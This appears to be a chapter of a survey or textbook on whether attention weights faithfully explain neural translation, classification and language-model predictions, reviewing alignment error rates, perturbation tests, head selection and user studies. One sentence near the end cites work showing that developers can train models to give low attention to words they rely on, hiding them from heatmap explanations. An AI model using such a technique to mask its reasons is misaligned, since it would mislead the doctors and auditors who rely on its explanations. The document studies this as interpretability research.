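In question answering, annotators mark the evidence for a whole answer. In translation, they can mark it for each output word by linking that word to the source word or words it translates. These links form a word alignment. RWTH Aachen University has published a manual alignment of 508 German–English sentence pairs, with 10,534 links. A translation model also computes separate attention weights for each output word, so researchers can compare the weights with the alignment word by word.

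Alignment links are yes-or-no, while attention weights are graded. The tutorial *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) notes that annotators can't be asked to put exact numerical weights on pairs of words. Researchers therefore usually convert attention weights into links by keeping only the source word with the largest weight for each output word.

### Alignment error rate

Annotators mark some links as sure and others as merely possible. Let $S$ be the sure links, $P$ the sure and possible links together, and $A$ the links taken from the model. The alignment error rate, which Och and Ney introduced in 2000, is

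$$\text{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|} .$$

A model might translate "Sie hat das Haus gesehen" as "She saw the house". German forms this past tense with an auxiliary, "hat", and a participle, "gesehen".

| English word | Sure link | Possible link | Source word with the largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| She | Sie | | Sie |
| saw | gesehen | hat | hat |
| the | das | | Haus |
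| house | Haus | | Haus |

Of the model's four links, two are sure and a third is possible, so the error rate is 1 − (2 + 3)/(4 + 4) = 0.375. If the largest weight for "saw" had been on "gesehen", three links would have been sure and the rate would have been 1 − (3 + 3)/(4 + 4) = 0.25.

For "the", weights of 0.45 on "Haus" and 0.44 on "das" count as the same error as a weight of 0.99 on "Haus". The conversion also allows only one link per output word. If the annotators had marked both "hat" and "gesehen" as sure, even the best possible attention weights would have had an error rate of 0.11.

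### How closely recurrent models follow the alignment

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, compared attention with the output of fast-align, a program that produces alignments automatically. The source word with the largest attention weight matched fast-align's choice for 72.5% to 78.0% of output words in five of their six translation directions, but for only 14.9% from German to English. In their example sentence, every link seems to be off by one position, yet the system translated well. They knew of no intuitive explanation.

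Encoder mixing could be one cause of the shift in attention. If the encoder stored what the decoder needs from each word in the vector next to it, the decoder could attend to the neighbor and still get the right word. The five other systems show that mixing doesn't necessarily cause such a shift.

Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, trained two German–English systems and compared their attention with the hand-made alignments. The simpler system had an error rate of 0.60. The other, which feeds the result of each attention step into the next, had an error rate of 0.37, close to the 0.31 of GIZA++, a standard alignment program. It also translated the same sentences better, with a BLEU score of 27.2 compared with 23.9 for the simpler system.

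Other researchers had mixed results when they trained attention to match alignments. Ghader and Monz looked for the reason in the parts of speech. In the better system, 68% of the attention for English nouns went to the aligned source words, compared with only 49% for verbs. The average mismatch between attention and alignment, measured over all the weights, was almost twice as large for verbs, yet the system predicted verbs more accurately than nouns.

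The rest of the verbs' attention went partly to words that help determine the verb's form. Adverbs, including negation, received 16% of it, and auxiliaries, subjects and objects received 9% each. Another 14% went to punctuation, possibly because this system's encoder reads only from left to right, so the vector at a final full stop can summarize the whole sentence.

Ghader and Monz conclude that translating verbs requires attention to words other than the aligned one. Their results show only that such attention is compatible with good predictions. The predictions might be good because verbs are easier to guess from the English words already written. Showing that the extra attention is necessary would require removing it and checking whether the verb translations get worse.

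### Why the aligned word is often not the whole reason

There are good linguistic reasons to expect attention to differ from word alignment, though. German "sie" can mean "she" or "they", and the verb shows which, since "sie sieht" means "she sees" and "sie sehen" means "they see". An annotator links "she" to "sie". But changing the verb would change "she" to "they", so a model that puts much of its weight on "sieht" when it writes "she" is attending to a word that affects the translation.

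Tense can work the same way. "Er kommt morgen" becomes "He will come tomorrow". The German verb is in the present tense, so "will" comes from "morgen" (tomorrow). The meaning of an idiom depends on several words together. "Ins Gras beißen", literally "to bite into the grass", means "to die", and a model that attended only to "beißen" would lack the information to produce "die" unless the encoder had already combined the words.

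That last condition also means perfect agreement with the alignment can mislead. If the encoder has copied the verb's number into the vector at "sie", the model can put all its attention on "sie" and get the pronoun right. The alignment error is then zero, but the heatmap doesn't show the verb's influence.

Other output words depend mainly on what the model has already written. After "ladies and", an English translation will almost certainly continue with "gentlemen", whatever the source word. The attention weights over the source must still add up to 1.

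Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, measured how often a recurrent German–English model produces the same word after its attention weights are changed. They altered the weights for one output word at a time by shuffling them, making them uniform, or removing the largest. At least one of these changes left the output word the same for 68% of function words, such as "the" and "of", but only 21% of content words. The marker that ends the sentence stayed the same 94% of the time. Among content words, "course" stayed the same in 87% of cases and "states" in 73%, probably because "of" and "united" often come before them.

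Function words still depend on the source sentence. When Moradi and colleagues set all the attention weights to zero, so that the decoder received no context vector, it still produced only 9% of the function words, all of them commas, and none of the content words. Most function words apparently depend more on a rough summary of the source sentence than on a particular word in it.

### Wrong as alignment, informative about the prediction

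A transformer for translation can use its attention weights to control how much it takes from the source. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, found this by studying the attention from the decoder to the encoded source in a German–English model with six layers of four heads. Measured against hand-made word alignments, the best layer had an error rate of 47.7%. About 61% of that layer's errors were of types in which the end-of-sentence marker or the final punctuation mark received the largest weight instead of the aligned word.

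To find out why, they estimated how much each prediction depended on the source and how much on the words already written. They added random noise to the source words' input vectors, with a standard deviation of 1% of each vector's length, and recorded how much the probability of the output word varied:

$$C_{\text{source}}(y_t) = \operatorname{Var}_n \big[\, P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \hat{x}^{(n)}) \,\big] .$$

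Here $\hat{x}^{(n)}$ is the $n$-th noisy copy of the source, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the words written before $y_t$. They then repeated this with noise on $y_{<t}$ and a clean source. For "gentlemen", the words already written contributed a lot, especially "ladies", according to the gradients. The model also put a large weight on the end tokens for "gentlemen".

The connection arises because the model had learned to make the vector that attention passes on from an end token almost zero in length, as with the attention sinks described earlier. The decoder adds the result of attention to its own state, which reflects the English words so far. A weight of 0.8 on such a token leaves only 0.2 for the source words that contribute anything, so the decoder's state dominates the sum. In five training runs, the model always made the vector from one of the two end tokens nearly zero, though not always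 the same token.

So a large weight on the full stop is wrong as an alignment, but an analyst can infer from it that the model is taking little from the source. This is good evidence for part of the claim in the paper's full title, that attention weights "largely explain model predictions". It concerns the balance between source and earlier output, and doesn't show that the remaining weights rank the source words correctly. The evidence also comes mostly from one worked example and from patterns across parts of speech, without a correlation coefficient over the test set. And an analyst can interpret the weights this way only after checking which token's vector is empty.

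When Ferrando and Costa-jussà ignored the end tokens and took the largest remaining weight, the error rate fell from 47.7% to 39.3%. The model was therefore still attending to some aligned words, but much of the mismatch has other causes. One is that function words often attend to the next content word, as "the" does to "Haus" in the example above.

They also report a much lower alignment error rate, 29.8%, when the weights at each step are paired with the word the decoder has just written, which it reads as input, rather than the word it is about to predict. The rate is lower because early layers tend to attend to the input word's counterpart in the source. But the decoder has already written that word, so these weights explain little about why the model chooses the next one.

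### Measuring and training faithfulness

*Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar, 2021) turns the earlier tests into a score, the share of output words that change under all three alterations of the weights, which now include several random shuffles. The paper rejects alignments as a standard for faithfulness because an explanation should be faithful to a model's mistakes too. One of its models translated "es ist alles hier" (it's all here) as "it's all right", and altering the attention didn't change the output. The model presumably produced "right" because "it's all right" is a common English phrase, and linking the word to a German one couldn't show that.

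The scores of their recurrent German–English model can be compared with the part-of-speech results from the other two studies, all in percent.

| English word | Attention on aligned words (Ghader and Monz) | Words that change in every test (Moradi and colleagues) | Words with over half their attention on end tokens (Ferrando and Costa-jussà) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 73 | 84 | 7 |
| Nouns | 68 | 63 | 24 |
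| Adjectives | 66 | 68 | 13 |
| Punctuation | 55 | 19 | not given |
| Adverbs | 50 | 66 | 17 |
| Verbs | 49 | 47 | 12 |
| Adpositions | 47 | 30 | 49 |
| Determiners | 45 | 35 | 9 |
| Pronouns | 45 | 42 | 14 |
| Particles | 36 | 13 | 34 |

The first two columns order the parts of speech similarly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.73, and punctuation is the main exception. In recurrent models, then, attention tends to follow the alignment for the same kinds of word whose prediction depends on it. In the transformer, nouns attend to the end tokens more often than verbs do. This doesn't contradict Ghader and Monz, because a verb that attends to its subject is still attending to a source word, though not the aligned one. The transformer also splits rare words into pieces, and the last pieces often attend to the end tokens, which may affect nouns more.

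Moradi and colleagues then trained models to score higher. They added a term to the training loss that penalizes the model if it still gives its original output word $\hat{y}$ a high probability after the weights have changed:

$$L = -\log p(Y \mid X) + \lambda \log p(\hat{y} \mid X, \text{altered weights}) .$$

Training with this term from the start worked poorly, so they first trained an ordinary model and then fine-tuned it with the term. They also capped the term, because lowering an already small probability has little benefit.

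| Model | Content words | Function words | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech–English, ordinary | 78% | 33% | 19.7 |
| Czech–English, fine-tuned | 89% | 82% | 20.4 |
| German–English, ordinary | 76% | 32% | 24.9 |
| German–English, fine-tuned | 89% | 86% | 25.2 |

Translation quality, measured by BLEU, improved slightly even compared with ordinary models that also had extra training. A different penalty, which made the attention weights more concentrated, didn't raise the scores. More concentrated attention weights therefore don't necessarily reflect input importance more faithfully.

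The gains are less convincing as evidence of faithfulness, because the models were tested on the same alterations they had trained on. The training did transfer somewhat to other alterations. Training only on shuffled weights raised the share of Czech–English function words that changed under uniform weights from 48% to 97%. But all three tests measure whether the output depends on the weights, and it can do so even when the highlighted words aren't the reasons for the output, as in the shortcuts described for classification. The largest gains are for function words, which an ordinary model predicts mostly from its own earlier output. As with the remedies for classifiers, the new heatmaps can't explain the original model's choices.

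### Large language models that translate

A large language model usually has no separate attention to the source sentence. The instruction, the source sentence and the translation so far are all in one text, and attention is divided among them. In *Salute the Classic* (2024), attention averaged over the 32 layers of a fine-tuned Llama 2 model gave no usable alignment. When the model translated "Heute gehe ich in den Park", nearly every English token attended most to "in".

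Selecting heads works far better. In *AlignAtt4LLM*, Fuxa and Macháček (2026) used attention in a Gemma 4 model to translate speech while the speaker is still talking. The system stops producing text when attention peaks on a source word beyond those it has safely received. They scored all 336 heads against word alignments and kept the best eight for each language pair. The table shows how often attention peaked on the aligned source word in held-out examples.

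| Translation from English | Best 8 heads | All 336 heads |
|---|---|---|
| German | 90.4% | 68.5% |
| Chinese | 93.5% | 65.8% |
| Italian | 91.9% | 67.4% |

In a separate check on 78 short texts, only 17% of the attention was on the source and 81% was on other parts of the prompt, so a raw heatmap would mostly show the instruction and earlier output. Better alignment made little difference to the translations. For German, quality was nearly the same with eight heads (0.879 on an automatic measure) as with all of them (0.885), and the system with eight was faster.

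Fuxa and Macháček chose the heads using alignments produced by GPT-5-mini, so the accuracy of such alignments matters. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports a human check of a different model-based aligner on 50 English–Chinese examples, which found a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.87. That may be good enough for choosing heads, since two different aligners gave 13 of the same top 15 heads for Chinese, but it is a weak basis for judging whether the attention for a particular word is right.

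Some heads that don't follow the alignment also matter. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) sorts the crucial heads into three groups. Some attend to source words, others attend to cues such as the name of the language or a colon, and others spread their weight evenly over the text. Disabling any of these heads may ruin a translation, but only the first group's weights could show which source word the model was translating.

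In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) looked for important heads by measuring their effect on the output, without using alignments. They gave models example translations followed by a new sentence, then corrupted the examples by mixing the target languages or by pairing sentences with unrelated ones. They replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts and measured how far the probability of the correct next token recovered. Across 20 translation directions, fewer than 1% of heads stood out. The heads that carried the target language were mostly different from those that carried the instruction to preserve meaning.

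This experiment can't settle whether alignment heads are faithful. The intact and spoiled prompts contain the same sentence to translate, and averaging over many prompts removes the particular word that a head looked up. The method therefore finds heads that carry information about which task to do, and would tend to miss heads that fetch the next source word. Lasnier and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues (2026) disabled alignment heads and showed that translation depends on them. A more direct test of these heads' weights would remove or replace single source words and check whether the weights predict which output words change, as AT2 does for passages in question answering.

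## When a low correlation counts against attention

To get from a low correlation to the conclusion that attention doesn't explain the output, one needs four premises:

1. The comparison measure, such as gradients or leave-one-out, is the right standard for the task.
2. The correlation coefficient reflects the words that matter.
3. The model relies on its attention weights.
4. Someone is presenting the weights as the model's reasons.

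A low correlation is not evidence for or against attention weights if the importance scores they are compared with are wrong, or if the coefficient mostly reflects unimportant words. If the model doesn't rely on its attention weights, a heatmap of them is a poor explanation whatever the correlation. If the weights are only used to help a reader find useful passages, correlation with importance is the wrong test.

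### Testing the comparison measure

Whether attention correlates strongly with input importance can depend on how importance is measured. On XSum, a dataset of very short news summaries, *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) reports a rank agreement of 0.75 between attention and DeepLIFT, but 0.54 between attention and LIME.

A basic check is whether the comparison measure itself does better than randomly chosen words. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) ran this check in *ICE* on attention and gradients, using seven language models and four datasets. They kept only the 20% of tokens that a method ranked highest and recorded how much of the original prediction remained. They did the same with 50 random selections of the same size. A method's win rate is the share of random selections it beats, so 50% is chance level.

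With deletion as the removal method, gradients had a win rate below 50% in 14 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, while attention did in 4. Several of the 14 rates are only just below 50%, so it is fairer to call gradients "no better than random" there than "worse". Even so, a low correlation with gradients would not count against attention in those 14 combinations. In one film review, attention highlighted "gorgeous" and "seductive" while gradients highlighted "a" and "movie".

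The result can also depend on how words are removed. Basu and Chakraborty repeated the test, replacing the removed words with words from other texts. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.2 on the inference pairs of e-SNLI, attention's win rate dropped from 86.4% to 42.6%, while the rate for gradients stayed near 83%. For Qwen 2.5 on the same dataset, attention scored about 77% with both methods, and on short texts the median gap was under 2 points. Changing the method moved attention across their 55% threshold for positive evidence in 5 of 28 combinations. A result is therefore stronger evidence if it holds under both methods.

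Human rationales can't serve as a substitute. In three models on e-SNLI, the correlation between a text's win rate and its overlap with the human rationale was below 0.04. With samples of about 400 texts, a weak correlation could have gone undetected, but probably not one above 0.14.

### Testing whether the important words differ

To check whether two rankings differ on which words are important, one can compare their comprehensiveness by deleting the top words of each. One deletes the five words with the largest attention weights, restores the text, and then deletes the five that gradients rank highest. If only the second deletion changes the output much, the low correlation reflects a real mismatch. If both have a similar, large effect, the top words are either shared or different but equally good as evidence, and the low correlation does not count against the attention weights.

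### Other weights, same output

The uniform-attention baseline shows whether a model could do without selective weights. Jain and Wallace tested whether a trained model relies on its own attention weights by looking for very different weights that gave the same output. They acknowledged that some of these might mark another good reason for the same output, as when a review contains both "waste" and "dull". Such weights are also easy to find in binary classification for a mathematical reason.

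A binary classifier's output depends on a single number, the weighted average of the words' polarities:

$$z = \sum_i \alpha_i p_i .$$

Suppose three words have polarities of 4, 2 and 0. Weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 give $z = 2$, and so do weights of 0, 1 and 0. The probability of a positive label is 0.88 both times, although no word has weight in both versions. An average IMDB review has 179 words, so 178 weights can vary freely, or 177 if $z$ is fixed. When $z$ is large, it can vary too, because the logistic function gives a probability within 0.01 of 1 for any $z$ above about 4.6, and Jain and Wallace allowed a tolerance of 0.01 for classification.

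In open question answering, the model has to score many possible answers. In the passage "Sandra travelled to the garden. John travelled to the kitchen.", the vector at each place name mostly supports that place as the answer, so moving the weight from "garden" to "kitchen" changes the answer. The weight could move without changing the answer only if it went to another position that holds "garden". Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that the alternative weights found for question answering fell on another occurrence of the right word, and that shuffling the weights changed the output considerably on the CNN questions.

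This difference arises because the words of an article support many different answers, while every word in a review can only push toward one of two labels. Finding other weights that give the same label for a review is therefore nearly guaranteed and proves little. If weights on unrelated words gave the same name in a CNN article, that would be much stronger evidence against the heatmap, because it would mean the encoder had spread the answer through the text. Degrees of freedom don't explain the difference, since fixing the output among 25 candidate names removes only 24 of them and leaves hundreds in a 761-word article.

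### How much weights vary anyway

How much attention weights change when the same model is retrained also affects how remarkable alternative weights are. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same classifier with eight random seeds, which set its starting values. They compared the attention weights using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 0.69.

The weights were surprisingly stable across random seeds on SST but varied widely for patients without diabetes. The very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients are less impressive, because retraining with a new seed can also produce large differences. The SST result is harder to interpret because that model barely needs its attention weights, and weights can be stable without being necessary.

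Variation between seeds doesn't by itself make the weights unfaithful, because two training runs may produce models that rely on different words. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) compared classifiers that differed only in their initial parameters, and found that importance methods ranked the words differently even when the predictions were the same. Checking whether the weights are faithful therefore requires measuring both attention and importance in every run. If they change together, the weights are tracking a real difference between the models, but if the weights change while the importance scores stay the same, the weights are arbitrary.

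*Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) has a design that would suit this. It fine-tunes 200 copies of a transformer per dataset, keeps the equally accurate ones, and compares their explanations on texts they all label alike. But instead of attention weights, it studies layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network.

### The frozen-weights test

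Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained complete models to reproduce the original predictions while attending to different words. This is a stricter test than searching for new weights one text at a time, because one set of parameters has to produce the weights for every text. On all four datasets they tried, a model's weights could differ substantially from the original ones (an average divergence above 0.4) with no real loss in F1. At a divergence of about 0.65, F1 fell slightly on SST, from 0.83 to 0.81, but more on Diabetes, from 0.78 to 0.69.

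To test whether these alternative weights were as informative as the originals, they froze each set and imposed it on the context-free classifier described earlier. The table gives the classifier's F1 scores with each set.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the context-free classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
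| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Alternative recurrent model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On SST and IMDB, the alternative weights are worse than uniform ones. Two sets of weights can therefore lead to the same prediction in a recurrent model even though only one marks informative words. The exception is the Anemia dataset, where Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute the different result to uneven labels and a few telling words that the alternative model can't easily avoid.

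The results also weaken, but don't remove, the earlier doubt that the original weights might help the simple classifier only by passing on the recurrent model's prediction. The alternative models for SST and IMDB predicted about as well as the originals, so their weights could have passed on the label too, yet those weights didn't help the classifier.

The test is good evidence that the original weights aren't arbitrary, but it doesn't show that the recurrent model itself used the words they weight most heavily, because its encoder may have copied the same information to other positions.

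### Reasons or reading aids

Attention weights don't always need to show the model's reasons. A reviewer sorting hundreds of medical abstracts may only want to see quickly where each one describes its method. Highlights based on the weights then need to help the reviewer find that passage, and only a study with readers can show whether they do.

Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, had five medical experts each sort 200 abstracts by study type. The transformer XLNet suggested a label, and in most conditions the display marked words by their attention weights, averaged over the heads of the last layer. The model was accurate, with an average F1 of 0.97, but the experts didn't find the highlights very helpful. For systematic reviews, the mean rating was 2.58 out of 5 when background shading showed the weights and 1.75 when bars under the words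 did. The experts rated the model's predicted probability above 4 throughout.

The rating depends on the display, so it doesn't measure the weights alone. With only five experts, the averages may also reflect personal taste. And a rating doesn't show whether the highlights made anyone faster or more accurate, which is what matters for a reading aid.

### When a high correlation misleads

A high correlation can hide the direction of a word's effect, as with "bad" in the earlier review of a "great movie". In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022), Liu, Li and colleagues measured how often this happens by removing the item with the most weight and checking the model's confidence in its original label. If the confidence rose, the item had been lowering it, and they counted a violation. They found violations in 31% of cases on Yelp, 28% on AG News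 and 40% on VQA 2.0, a dataset of questions about images. On the image questions, they found many violations even where the weights correlated well with the size of each region's effect.

The comparison covered six tasks, including sentiment analysis, topic classification, natural language inference and question answering. For methods with signed scores, a violation means the score had the wrong sign.

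| Method | Violations, non-transformer models | Violations, transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Attention weights | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Attention × vector length | 24.4% | 42.3% |
| Integrated Gradients | 9.5% | 41.9% |
| Attention × gradient | 6.9% | 28.7% |

In one comparison, attention weights in transformers were barely better than random scores. But these transformers answered questions about images, and the weights came from the last attention layer, without any selection of useful heads. Attention weights may perform better in text models with better-chosen heads.

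The test also counts any rise in confidence as a violation, however small. Removing a word that hardly matters will raise confidence about half the time, so some violations only mean that the top word was unimportant. One of Liu and colleagues' comparisons suggests this is common on AG News. Multiplying attention by the size of the gradient, without its sign, reduced violations from 28% to 7%. Keeping the original top word and adding only the sign reduced them to 18%. Choosing a more influential word therefore helped more than knowing the direction of the word's effect. On Yelp, the two changes helped about equally.

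Language models also have heads that suppress the words they attend to. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes one in GPT-2 Small that has this effect for 92.6% of the vocabulary. When this head puts a large weight on "garden", the model usually becomes less likely to write "garden" next. The absolute value of the word's leave-one-out score would still be large.

Developers can hide words that a model uses by training it to give them low attention weights, as Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues showed in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019).

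### Trust and reliance

Even a heatmap that correctly marks the important parts of the input may not help people understand the model. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) wanted to study trust in a setting where attention matches importance. They chose image classification because earlier work had reported a good match there, but they didn't measure the match themselves.

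In the study, 180 psychology students were randomly assigned to nine groups. All the groups saw bird photographs with a network's predictions, and eight also saw explanations. Five kinds of explanation were heatmaps of important image regions. The other three kinds described one each of the following: concepts that mattered for the prediction, contrasting features, and changes that would have led to a different answer. The students then guessed which images the network would classify correctly. Justified positive trust is the share of correct predictions the students expected to be correct, and justified negative trust is the share of errors they expected. Reliance combines the two.

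Students who saw heatmaps did not differ significantly in trust or reliance from those who saw no explanation. Concept-based explanations and those that showed what would change the answer significantly increased both. Students rated the heatmaps between 1.5 and 2.1 out of 9 for usefulness, and the other three kinds of explanation between 6.1 and 7.4.

The title goes further than this result supports. The network had no attention layer, and the five heatmaps came from methods such as LIME and gradients, which researchers usually compare attention with. The study is still relevant, because if LIME's own heatmap didn't help these students predict the network's errors, an attention heatmap wouldn't become helpful just by matching it perfectly. Text may be different, since a reader can often see at once why "dull" would matter, while a bright patch on a bird's wing needs interpretation.

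### A topic classifier with a tau of 0.1

In Jain and Wallace's classifier for hockey and baseball posts, attention weights correlate weakly with gradients (mean Kendall's tau of about 0.1), and the correlation is statistically significant in fewer than half of the posts. The low correlation alone may not mean that attention fails here.

The average post has 115 words, so tau would be only 0.10 even if the two rankings agreed perfectly on the six most important words and ordered the rest randomly. The heatmap could therefore be marking "puck" and "goalie" correctly despite a low tau. Leave-one-out can also understate the importance of repeated evidence, because removing one word leaves the repetitions in place. But length and repetition can't fully explain the low correlation, since film reviews are longer and often repetitive too, and their tau is 0.37.

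Earlier tests of this kind of model provide better evidence. The model does almost as well with uniform weights, and its encoder spreads information about the topic across the post, so the shaded words may have little to do with the prediction.

A developer therefore shouldn't present this heatmap as the model's reasons, though not because of the tau of 0.1. The failure also doesn't apply to topic classification in general, since Tutek and Šnajder's tied version of the classifier depended heavily on its weights and was no less accurate.

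### A clinical heatmap

Suppose a hospital's model reads a patient's notes and predicts whether the patient will die within a year. A doctor sees the predicted risk and a heatmap of the attention weights, and takes the shaded words as the reasons for the prediction when judging whether to trust it. Jain and colleagues warn that misleading rationales may be particularly harmful in medicine.

Attention helps their mortality model, which has an area under the ROC curve of 0.83, compared with 0.74 for a recurrent model without an attention layer. But the model still reached 0.82 when they trained it with fixed weights based on a logistic regression. It evidently needs some way to pick out words from almost 4,000, but it doesn't need the particular weights that attention learned.

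The tau of about 0.34 isn't decisive, because in such long notes it mostly reflects how minor words are ranked. In separate tests, the hospital could delete the shaded words from a patient's notes, the words that gradients rank highest, and the same number of random words. If deleting the shaded words changes the predicted risk no more than deleting random ones, while deleting the gradient-ranked words changes it a lot, the low correlation counts against the heatmap. The display should also show which words raise the predicted risk and which lower it. Otherwise a doctor could mistake a reassuring finding for a warning.

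The diabetes classifier shows why the hospital shouldn't rely on tau instead. Its heatmaps are more trustworthy for patients with diabetes than for other patients, but tau is lower for the patients with diabetes. If the hospital trusted the heatmaps with a higher tau, it would favor the less trustworthy ones.
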